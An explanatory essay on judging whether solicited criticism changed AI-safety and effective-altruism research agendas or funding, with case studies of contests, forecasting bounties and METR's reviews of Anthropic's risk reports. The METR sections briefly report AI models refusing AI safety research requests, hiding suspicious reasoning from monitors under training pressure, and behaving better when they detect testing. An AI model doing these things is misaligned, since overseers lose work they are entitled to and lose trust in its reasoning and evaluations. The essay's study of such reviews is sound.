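# How to tell whether solicited criticism changed a research agenda or a funding priority

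## What solicited criticism is and what would count as a change

Solicited criticism is criticism that an organisation, or its funder, asks for or offers to pay for. Charitable funders and research groups use it to find mistakes in their own work before they waste more money or time. Several have done so in AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) gave one reason for paying in *Announcing a contest*. An unprofitable company eventually fails, but a nonprofit can keep raising money even if its work achieves little, so someone has to supply the missing feedback deliberately.

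The buyers usually hope to improve either a research agenda or a funding priority. A research agenda is the set of questions a group has chosen to work on and its methods for them. A funding priority is the share of money a funder gives, or plans to give, to one kind of work over another. Outsiders must judge whether either changed from indicators, which are observable facts that serve as evidence of an effect.

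### Four ways of asking

In a commissioned review, an organisation picks experts to assess a particular document or programme. The US funder Open Philanthropy did this with papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and with Joseph Carlsmith's report on the dangers of power-seeking AI. A contest is open to anyone and pays the best entries; Vaintrob and colleagues set aside $100,000 for critical writing about effective altruism. Red teaming here means assigning people to look for errors in an organisation's own research or reasoning, though in AI the term more often means attacking a model to expose its flaws. GiveWell, a global health funder, has red-teamed its own research, and the Red Team Challenge, a training programme, had teams of two to four people critique a single claim and publish the result.

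A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each success. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The group's *About Us* page offers $100 for any error found in its work, and at least $250 to anyone who changes the forecasters' minds about an important forecast so much that they would have written the scenario substantially differently.

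Payment terms like these determine what a payout for criticism can show. A $100 bounty shows that the forecasters accepted a correction, which might be trivial, and a $250 bounty shows that they changed their minds. Judges in the 2022 contest had to consider how much an entry had changed their view of something important, and a marked rise or fall in confidence counted as a change. The Future Fund, another funder, tied prizes to changes in its own stated probabilities.

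### From reading to changed work

For criticism to change what an organisation does, people there have to read it, change their beliefs, revise their plans, reallocate money or staff, and change the work itself. Each step has its own indicators, and the effect can stop at any of them.

| Link | What an outsider can observe | Why the effect may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads it | A reply, a thank-you note, a payment | The reader has no say over the plan |
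| A belief moves | A stated update (a public statement by the criticised party that its view or plan has changed), a revised probability | No pending choice depends on that belief |
| A plan moves | A new strategy document, a project added or dropped | The organisation has already committed the money |
| Money or staff move | Grant records, budgets, job advertisements, hires | The new money pays for the old work under a new description |
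| The work changes | Papers, methods, code | The organisation may later reverse the change |

Researchers who study how officials use social science describe a similar sequence. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists what had become of their research over the previous five years. The ladder had six rungs: sending the results to practitioners, having them read and understood, having them cited, seeing efforts to adopt them, seeing them influence decisions, and seeing them applied. Of 1,229 scholars, 361 (29%) never sent their results, and 412 (33%) reached the top rung. Solicited criticism largely avoids the problem at the first rung, where more scholars stopped than at any other, because the recipient has asked for it. The percentages probably overstate the scholars' success, since they rated their own influence and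 an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. Critics who report that they changed a funder's mind may likewise overstate their influence.

Criticism submitted to a contest can still fail to reach the people who could act on it. Vaintrob and colleagues promised that at least two people would read every entry, but a judge may have no authority over the plan being criticised. The organisers also invited entrants to name one to three people who most needed to heed the critique, and offered to forward it where they could, but those people did not have to read it.

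Criticism of the *AI 2027* forecasts seemed at first to lead only to clearer wording, but it later had a larger effect. Peter Johnson objected that the forecasters' model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder" relied so heavily on an assumed accelerating trend that huge changes in the starting conditions hardly mattered. In *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project blog post answering early critics, the forecasters conceded that they had implemented the trend in a quick and dirty way. They promised to make the wording clearer but kept the forecast.

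A second critic, who writes as titotal, then criticized the same model at length. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports the effect of fixing everything the two critics had raised. With one forecaster's settings, the median date in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes, but the *Response* still rejects most of titotal's criticisms. An observer who had checked only the first reply would have recorded a promise of better wording and missed the later change in the date.

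An observer who checked much later and compared only the first and last dates might also have missed some of the critics' effect. Three months after releasing a replacement model, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its forecasts earlier again in response to new evidence, with one member's median for a related milestone going from late 2029 to mid 2028.

People can also change what they do without first changing their minds. DARE is a drug-prevention course that American police and schools promoted for decades. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a study of districts in four states where randomised evaluations had found that children who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. The districts went on offering it. Patton, in *MISUSE*, writes that some districts felt forced to drop a course that local people still supported once federal funding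 depended on a list of approved, evidence-based programmes. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) calls it "imposed use" when a mandate requires people to act on research. A funder who reads a critique of a grantee and cuts the grant can likewise change the grantee's work without changing the grantee's opinions.

### Three kinds of use

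The DARE research belongs to a literature on what officials do with evaluations of their own programmes. The best-known author in that literature is the Harvard scholar Carol Weiss, whose 1979 article distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. AcaWiki's summary of the article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, quotes her judgement that most studies come and go "without leaving any discernible mark" on policy. Most later writers use three categories, which *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces to other researchers in 1977 and 1978.

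Instrumental use changes a decision, as when a funder reads a review and declines to renew a grant it would otherwise have renewed. Conceptual use changes how people think, without leading to a specific act that they could document. Symbolic use supports a decision already made on other grounds. Another form of symbolic use requires no findings, as when an official announces an evaluation to show that something is happening while the real remedy is delayed.

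Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use can be hard to separate, as Donald Pelz, one of those early researchers, showed with a few small cases that Alkin and King reproduce. If evidence persuades a decision maker to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the decision maker has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, the use is conceptual. If the decision maker then shows the same evidence to a committee to justify B, the use is symbolic. A favourable review of a research programme could easily have both conceptual and symbolic uses.

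Symbolic use is the troublesome category for anyone reading the indicators, because a grant memo can cite a critique that changed nothing. The funder may have already decided to cut the grant and wanted a respectable reason. A draft of the decision dated before the critique arrived would show this, if one exists. Vaintrob and colleagues anticipated the suspicion of symbolic use and wrote that their contest was not meant to make effective altruism look self-critical for show.

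Conceptual use creates the opposite difficulty, because criticism has an effect but leaves hardly any record. In the 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss argued that many decisions have no clear moment of choice. People in different offices take small steps that close off options, and no one sees until later that a decision has formed. Staff in that position act on what they already believe, so criticism influences them by becoming part of what everyone takes for granted. By then they may not remember where the idea came from. A count limited to documented decisions will miss these cases, and there may be many of them.

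Alkin and King describe another possibility, process use, in which people learn from taking part in an evaluation rather than from its findings. Planning what to measure can expose a weakness in a programme before anyone collects data. Similarly, a researcher who tidies up an argument for outside reviewers may find a flaw in it before they read it, in which case the change came from asking for criticism rather than from the criticism itself.

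Even with agreed categories, people can disagree about how much influence is enough. Weiss and Michael Quinn Patton argued at two meetings in 1987 over how often anyone used evaluations, although both accepted that evaluations sometimes led to decisions. According to Alkin and King, Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only basis for a decision or the overriding one, while Patton used a more generous definition. Weiss also tended to study large agencies and legislatures, while Patton tended to study smaller local programmes. One way to handle such a dispute is to state a credit share, the fraction of a change, from 0% to 100%, that an observer assigns to the criticism. Others can then contest a specific estimate, such as a funder's "about a third".

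### How much an indicator is worth

Some indicators deserve far more weight than others, and the likelihood ratio measures how much each one deserves. It is the probability of seeing the indicator if the criticism had an effect, divided by the probability of seeing it if the criticism had none. Multiplying the starting odds of an effect by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that a critique affected a funder, or odds of 1 to 4. The funder then sends a thank-you note. Polite funders send one almost regardless, so suppose the probability of a note is 95% if the critique had an effect and 90% if it didn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, which raises the chance of an effect from 20% to 21%. Now suppose the funder instead cancels a grant, and the record of the decision names the critique. This might happen 20% of the time if the critique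 had an effect, but only 1% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 20, which raises the odds to 5 to 1 and the chance to 83%.

Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through the closely related problem of whether one organisation's document influenced another's strategy. The table shows two of Befani's indicators alongside the two invented ones, with a starting probability of 20% in every case.

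| Indicator | Probability with an effect | Probability without | Ratio | Chance of an effect if seen | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note (invented) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |
| Cancelled grant, record names the critique (invented) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 83% | 17% |
| Broad alignment between the two documents (Befani) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |
| Large amounts of matching text (Befani) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% | 12% |

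The last column matters as much as the one before it. Two documents can agree for many reasons, so agreement proves little, but if they plainly disagree, influence is very unlikely. Evaluators call this a hoop test, because a claim of influence has to pass it to remain plausible. Matching text is closer to a "smoking gun", which is strong evidence of influence when present but much weaker evidence against it when absent. The named, cancelled grant is an extreme case. Its absence barely makes influence less likely, so finding no cancelled grants doesn't show that the criticism failed.

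All of these probabilities are judgements, and Befani warns about how evaluators shade them. In one example, a member of the supposedly influenced organisation, who is on good terms with the supposed influencer, says that the influence was real. An evaluator who wants that answer may treat the remark as conclusive and forget that the speaker could have other motives. Organisations that solicit criticism have such a motive, because they have paid for the exercise and perhaps advertised it. An observer also cannot multiply the ratios for a thank-you note, a blog post and an interview from the same programme officer as though they were independent, since one person's courtesy may explain all three. Putting numbers on the judgements does let readers dispute a specific estimate. A sceptic can reply that funders name critiques in cancellation records 10% of the time for show, which would reduce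 the ratio from 20 to 2.

### Effect and merit

Sometimes the right response to criticism is to change nothing. The criticism may be wrong, and acting on it would do harm. Patton quotes the evaluation scholar Marvin Alkin's remark that "nonuse of a poorly done evaluation is highly laudatory", and Alkin considered it misuse when people who should know better relied on a bad evaluation. A careful critique may also conclude that the original was sound. Vaintrob and colleagues were willing to give prizes to entrants who checked an argument and its sources and found that they held up, reasoning that people can then rely on the idea more freely. A funder who receives such a report and carries on as before has used it well, but the funder's grant records will look the same as if nobody had read it.

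Sound evidence can also have no effect, as when the DARE districts left it unused. An indicator of effect therefore does not measure the quality of the criticism. Landry and colleagues' survey supports this, since users' receptiveness, as the scholars perceived it, predicted progress up each of the first five rungs. Whether the work was quantitative or qualitative made a difference only at the first rung, and a focus on users' needs did not predict progress at any rung. Whether research has an effect seems to depend a good deal on the people receiving it.

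The number of changes an organisation makes in response to criticism is not a reliable measure of its openness. An organisation with careful plans gives its critics less to correct, and one that revises its agenda after every critique may have had a poor agenda or may give way too easily. The *AI 2027* forecasters paid a critic, corrected their model and continued to dispute most of the critique. Whether that was open-minded or stubborn depends on whether the points they rejected were right.

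## What organisations say they changed

Most organisations that ask for criticism publish something afterwards, such as a list of winners, a reply or a revised document. Outsiders can find these in minutes, while grant records and staffing decisions take far longer to trace. Some published statements are much stronger evidence of change than others. One way to rank them is to ask how likely the organisation would have been to say the same thing if nobody there had changed their mind.

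### From thanks to a changed decision

Thanks and prizes are the weakest evidence that criticism changed anything. An organisation will award prizes because it promised them and thank entrants out of politeness, whatever its staff thought of the entries.

Agreeing with a specific point is somewhat harder, because the organisation has to admit in writing that something it said was wrong or incomplete, and other critics can quote the admission. But agreeing is easy when nothing depends on the point, and people often agree with things they already believed. In their reply to their first critic, the *AI 2027* forecasters conceded a point but kept their forecast, which puts the reply at this level.

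A named change of estimate gives a quantity, its old and new values, and the critic who prompted the change. Anyone with a copy of the earlier publication can check the old value, and the new one has to be consistent with the organisation's other statements and decisions. For example, a funder that announces a 20% drop in a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness will face questions if it keeps funding the programme on the same terms. GiveWell came close to this after its own contest, when it said that one entry would change its estimate for a water-treatment programme by very roughly 5 to 10%. Staff could still adjust another input to cancel such a change, but only deliberately.

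Of the changes an organisation might report, a specific changed decision is the hardest to claim if the criticism had no real effect, because other people hold part of the evidence. If a funder says that a critique led it to end a grant, the grantee knows whether the grant ended and may know what reasons the funder gave at the time. An outsider still cannot easily rule out symbolic use of the critique, in which the funder cites it to justify a decision it had already made.

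If an organisation says a critique "may lead to" a change, an observer should count that only as agreement with the critique until the change appears.

The ranking concerns how well a statement shows that criticism had some effect, even a tiny one. When a research group corrects a misprint and credits the reader who found it, the change is named and its cause is almost certain. Silence is harder to interpret, because organisations have reasons to make real changes quietly. Announcing a new estimate means admitting that the old one was wrong, and announcing a cancelled grant may embarrass the grantee.

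### The Open Philanthropy contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited the public to challenge its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Entrants had to address either how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

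A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays. They gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and 33% to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The organisers said an essay could inform a judge by changing their central estimate, or by changing the spread of their probabilities around the same estimate. It could also clarify a concept well enough to show what research would be worth doing next, "even if the essay doesn't change anybody's probability distribution".

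Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner put the chance that AI systems would be deceptive by default at under 1%. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they found some arguments within an essay much more convincing than others. They liked some essays for arguing crisply towards conclusions they rejected. Schukraft added that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

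Most of the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest were sceptical of AI risk, so some readers concluded that the funder had become less worried about it, and one was upset by this. The organiser replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views very much. The winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the judges, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook. Another reader then asked which essays had changed which judges' minds, and how. An answer would have been a stated update, which the winners' announcement does not contain.

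The organisers had promised to award six prizes, so the probability of six winners was close to 100% whether or not the entries changed anyone's mind. For the contest as a whole, the likelihood ratio is about 1, which means the awards are almost no evidence that the entries changed minds.

A prize gives some information about the winning essay, because the judges compared entries. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of the 135 essays changed a judge's views and that each of the ten had a 30% chance of a prize. On average they would take three of the six prizes, so any given winner would have a 50% chance of having changed a judge's views, compared with 7% for an essay picked at random. This example assumes that some essays changed a judge's views. The *AI 2027* bounty for changing the forecasters' minds avoids this problem, because the forecasters don't have to pay anyone.

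In the reply, the organiser also warned against treating Open Philanthropy as having a single view. According to the contest rules, the judges' estimates before reading any entries ranged from about 10% to about 45% for the probability of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for the probability of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. If an essay moved the most confident judge on AGI by 2043 from 45% to 35% and left the least confident at 10%, the average of the two would fall from 27.5% to 22.5%, which would look like an institutional update. But if the judge at 10% controls the relevant budget, the essay gives no reason to expect different grants. A statement that "we" have updated is hard to interpret unless it identifies who changed which estimate and whether that person makes the relevant decisions.

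In the discussion below the announcement by Schukraft and Favaloro, the philosopher David Thorstad proposed bringing in outside experts as judges, because a panel drawn from one like-minded organisation would tend to reward arguments that fitted its existing outlook. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but answered that outsiders could not easily represent Open Philanthropy's point of view, and the aim was to update that view. Outside judges would be better placed to say whether a criticism was right, but only insiders can say whether it changed their minds. If an inside panel reports neither its updates nor its reasons, the public learns little about whether the criticism was right or whether it changed the panel's views.

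Alongside the six awards, Open Philanthropy announced another of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast existential risks. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's AI worldview, but did not say which belief had changed. The funder had also recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022, months before it launched the contest. Someone who didn't know the dates might have thought the criticism led to the grants.

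### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A detailed response to each criticism is more informative than a list of winners because it shows which points the organisation accepted and which it rejected, and makes unanswered points easy to notice. But the organisation decides what counts as a point, so it can accept nine small corrections, reject the one objection that threatened its conclusion, and truthfully report that it agreed with 90% of the criticism.

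Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has gone through several rounds of review in which the critic kept the list. It asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to comment publicly on its risk reports, which argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these, describes itself as practice for obligations that the company might later take on. Anthropic released it together with an internal review and METR's review.

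That first review produced an unusually clear example of a changed claim. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relies partly on this text to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to keep such reasoning out of the text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when METR asked about this, Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the reasoning. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

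This is good evidence of an effect. The first answer was in writing before METR asked its follow-up question, the new finding was less convenient for Anthropic, and METR itself described the sequence. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on reasoning in future, and it found Anthropic's suggested steps towards this promising. On the ranking above, the corrected claim counts as a named change and the suggested steps count as agreement.

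An earlier version of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell by 11, but METR noted that some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic's replies and revisions must have resolved more than 11 of the original ones. METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was low, and none of the remaining issues was serious enough to overturn it.

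The next round, on Claude Opus 4.6, is documented in more detail. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its report on February 11, METR sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already settled, and it listed all nine. One significant issue was that Anthropic had based a central argument on misalignment (a model acquiring goals its developers did not intend) arising from one stage of training, when it could also arise at others. The other was that Anthropic had not stated in testable terms what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

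METR (2026) published its reviews of both drafts and said it expected Anthropic's public report to follow the revised draft. Outsiders can therefore compare METR's objections before and after the revision without relying on Anthropic's account of the changes.

Some of METR's objections disappeared because METR changed its mind. It had questioned, for instance, why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had. METR withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause privately, although Anthropic had changed nothing. A shrinking list of objections can therefore mean that either side persuaded the other, and readers can tell which only if the list is itemised.

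Anthropic also had six days between receiving the draft review and returning its revision. That is enough time to rewrite an argument, but several of METR's recommendations required much more. METR wanted Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly 100%. It wanted several different models to check training tasks for bad incentives, in case one missed something, and a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous abilities than a survey of 16 employees. The removal of nine issues from the review doesn't show whether Anthropic did any of these things.

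Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey respondents thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Initially, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. If so, the five may have changed their answers without changing their minds.

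Staff surveys came up again in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR accepted the conclusion, largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research before fully automating it. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and asked for other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of the revisions Anthropic was expected to make, but still objected to the survey and the omission.

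METR complained in both 2025 and March 2026 that models might recognise when someone was testing them and behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also has a section on an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, the subject of METR's review in May. METR could have prompted either change, but Anthropic's own researchers were studying the same problems.

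ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. METR's verdicts can't explain this change, because METR had agreed with "very low" in March. The August report covered newer and more capable models, which are a likelier cause.

The reviews came too late to change Anthropic's decisions to release the models they covered. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its March review, and the 2025 review also covered models that Anthropic had already deployed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company with a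 veto can prevent an unflattering review from appearing, so readers who see a series of fairly friendly reviews cannot tell whether the veto influenced those reviews.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had changed its position on how fast AI was speeding up its own research. METR had criticised the old position shortly before, but Anthropic gave a different reason for the change. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies once the company observes or expects that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is a plausible cause.

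In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. It also says Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

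METR had far more access this time. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR published two documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the current pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier one.

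Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company gave two grounds for this determination: the abilities it expected later models to have, and its "overall rate of progress". It said that the behaviour of its existing models was not the reason. A day earlier, it had said of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, though it called that assessment uncertain.

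Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in an amendment filed on November 2, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. METR published its assessment three days later, so the published criticism cannot have caused the warning. METR could still have prompted it privately. Its staff had been asking Anthropic's researchers questions for eleven weeks, and Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment before publication, so the company knew at least some of the contents in advance.

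Anthropic's stated reason counts against giving METR much credit, though not decisively. METR thought that models in use in July might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic changed its decision because of what it expected next, and did not accept that the August assessment had been wrong. However, the "overall rate of progress" Anthropic cited is very close to what METR had spent the autumn measuring. In the announcement, Anthropic identifies the decision it changed but names no critic, so METR's share of the credit could be anywhere from nothing to a substantial fraction.

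Another response from Anthropic seems friendlier but is weaker evidence of change. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If he already held those views, METR's criticism did not change his mind about them. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether he should have changed his views more, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

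### Counting recommendations

Auditors have dealt with follow-up for much longer than AI companies have. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks each recommendation it makes and publishes the share that agencies have implemented after four years, which has usually been around three quarters. This method improves on a voluntary statement because it counts every recommendation, including those the agency ignored, and because the auditor decides whether the agency has done what was asked. The four-year wait also allows time for slow changes, such as new computer systems or regulations, which an agency could only promise in a reply written a week after the review.

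Auditors can easily inflate an implementation rate because they choose what to recommend. If agencies carried out 95% of easy recommendations, such as updating a manual, and 30% of hard ones, such as closing a programme, an auditor could raise the rate by making a larger share of its recommendations easy.

| What the auditor recommends | Expected number implemented | Implementation rate | Hard changes among them |
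|---|---|---|---|
| 6 easy and 4 hard changes | 6.9 of 10 | 69% | 1.2 |
| The same changes, with each easy one split in two | 12.6 of 16 | 79% | 1.2 |
| 9 easy changes and 1 hard one | 8.85 of 10 | 88.5% | 0.3 |

Splitting the easy recommendations raises the rate by ten points without changing what anyone does. Dropping most of the hard ones raises it further, even though the agency then makes only a quarter as many hard changes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because auditors who hear every year that their rate should be higher will gradually learn which requests agencies refuse, and agencies will welcome recommendations to do what they had already planned. If an agency rejects a difficult recommendation at first and adopts it in the sixth year, a rate of this kind also doesn't count it as adopted.

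The same distortion affects any count of accepted criticisms. METR removed nine issues after Anthropic's revision in March, but only two were significant by its own classification. Publishing the severity of each issue was more informative than reporting only the total, which could have implied that all nine were important. GAO partly does this by identifying priority recommendations for the heads of agencies. When a suggestion arrives, a funder could similarly record how much money or staff time it would take to carry out. GiveWell's log of 100 suggestions shows that an organisation can at least list them all.

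### Changes of mind that people do not notice

All these methods assume that people know when they have changed their minds. Psychologists have good evidence that they often don't.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published one of the early experiments in 1970. They asked university students how much control students should have over their university's courses. A week later the students wrote essays against student control, some believing they had a free choice. For those students, writing the essay shifted their opinions towards the position they had defended. The experimenters then asked half the students for their present opinion and the other half for the opinion they had given the week before. The two sets of answers were similar. Students whose opinions had shifted recalled their earlier opinion as close to their new one.

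George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested the same thing with live argument in 1973. They surveyed high school students on about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, they held discussions in groups of four. Three students in each group agreed about busing, and the fourth was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the other side. The arguments changed the students' opinions. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked against the first survey. Even so, students who had begun in favour of busing remembered having been, on average, against it. A comparison group that had no discussion recalled its original opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

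Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar pattern in 2018 with written arguments, which are closer to what critics send to funders. In two experiments, students reported whether they thought spanking was an effective way to discipline children, and later read a one-sided text that either supported or contradicted their view. Those who read a contradictory text were more likely to change their beliefs. They remembered their initial beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been, and students who had changed less remembered more accurately.

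If funders and researchers behave in the same way, their stated updates will miss some of the effects of criticism. A critique may persuade a programme officer who then sincerely reports that it contained nothing new. Courtesy and self-promotion have the opposite effect, leading organisations to overstate how much they changed, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The experiments may exaggerate the problem for organisations. Students had no access to their first answers, whereas a funder can reread its old strategy papers, and Anthropic could not have forgotten what it wrote on METR's checklist. Professionals may also remember their considered views on their own subject better than teenagers remember a survey answer. But an organisation can only check the views that somebody wrote down. The Open Philanthropy judges at least stated a range of probabilities before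 they read the essays, but a second range afterwards would have been better evidence than their recollections.

Gavin Leech, who read 170 entries as a judge in the 2022 contest on effective altruism, thinks the most important criticism is the most likely to be forgotten. In his account, a fundamental challenge rarely persuades anyone on first reading, but it makes readers slightly more likely to notice a problem the next time it comes up and give it a little more thought. After about three years of this, they hold different views, have forgotten the original critique and feel no gratitude to its author. Leech offered this as part of the reason the winning entries might not look fundamental. His example was a 2012 argument between some Marxists and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have guessed.

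The memory experiments make it believable that a person could change and keep no record of the cause. They do not show that a critique with no visible effect is working slowly, because in each experiment the change happened quickly and the experimenters could measure it. If Leech is right, a profound critique will leave no trace, but a useless one leaves no trace either, so the absence of a trace cannot tell them apart. Leech did make one claim that could be checked later, giving a 10% chance that a particular paper about longtermism would change his mind. His other comments show that a belief can change without changing a decision. An essay on aesthetics had changed his view of a criticism he used to consider shallow, but he still did not want to spend much money on the problem.

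Leech also noticed that most of the entries repeated a small number of points, some of them familiar since 2011. Effective altruists might have ignored their critics for a decade, the critics might not have read the earlier replies, or there might only be so many objections to make. To find out which, he and others planned a public tracker, modelled on software bug trackers, that would keep valid criticisms in view after the contest. If each criticism had a date and a status, an organisation that adopted an idea in 2025 could look up who had proposed it in 2022. Somebody would still have to recognise it as the same idea, which is difficult after people have spent three years absorbing it into their thinking.

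## Revised probability estimates

Writing probabilities down solves part of this memory problem. If a forecaster records a 5% chance of some event in 2021 and a 10% chance in 2022, nobody has to remember the first figure to know that it changed. The two figures don't show how much persuasion the change took, or whether a critic contributed to it.

### Measuring a shift

People usually describe such a change in percentage points, but how strong a reason a five-point change requires depends on the starting estimate. A weak reason is enough to move someone from 50% to 55%, but moving them from 5% to 10% takes a much stronger one, because they started out fairly sure that the event would not happen.

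A change from 5% to 10% is larger in odds than a change from 50% to 55%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 5% is 1 to 19 and 10% is 1 to 9. Going from 5% to 10% therefore multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, while going from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only about 1.2.

| Revision | Change in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
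|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.1 |

The multiplier is a likelihood ratio, applied here to the event itself. A forecaster who goes from 5% to 10% after reading a critique has treated it as evidence that is about twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. A change in odds is also the same size for a claim and its opposite. Raising an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 10% means lowering the estimated chance of avoiding it from 95% to 90%. The first change looks much larger, but the odds change by a factor of 2.1 in both cases.

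Although odds measure how far someone was persuaded, percentage points are the better guide to how much the new estimate should affect a budget. If a funder multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, the expected loss grows by the same amount when the probability rises from 50% to 55% as when it rises from 5% to 10%.

Forecasters often publish a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A two-year delay means much more if the old median was 2027 than if it was 2060, so it helps to ask how the probability of the event by a fixed deadline changed. When the *AI 2027* forecasters corrected their model, its median moved by 27 months, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which divides the odds by 2.9.

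A forecast can also change while its median stays the same, so tracking only the median can miss a revision. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, kept his median for AGI but gave more probability to both the next year and the distant future.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

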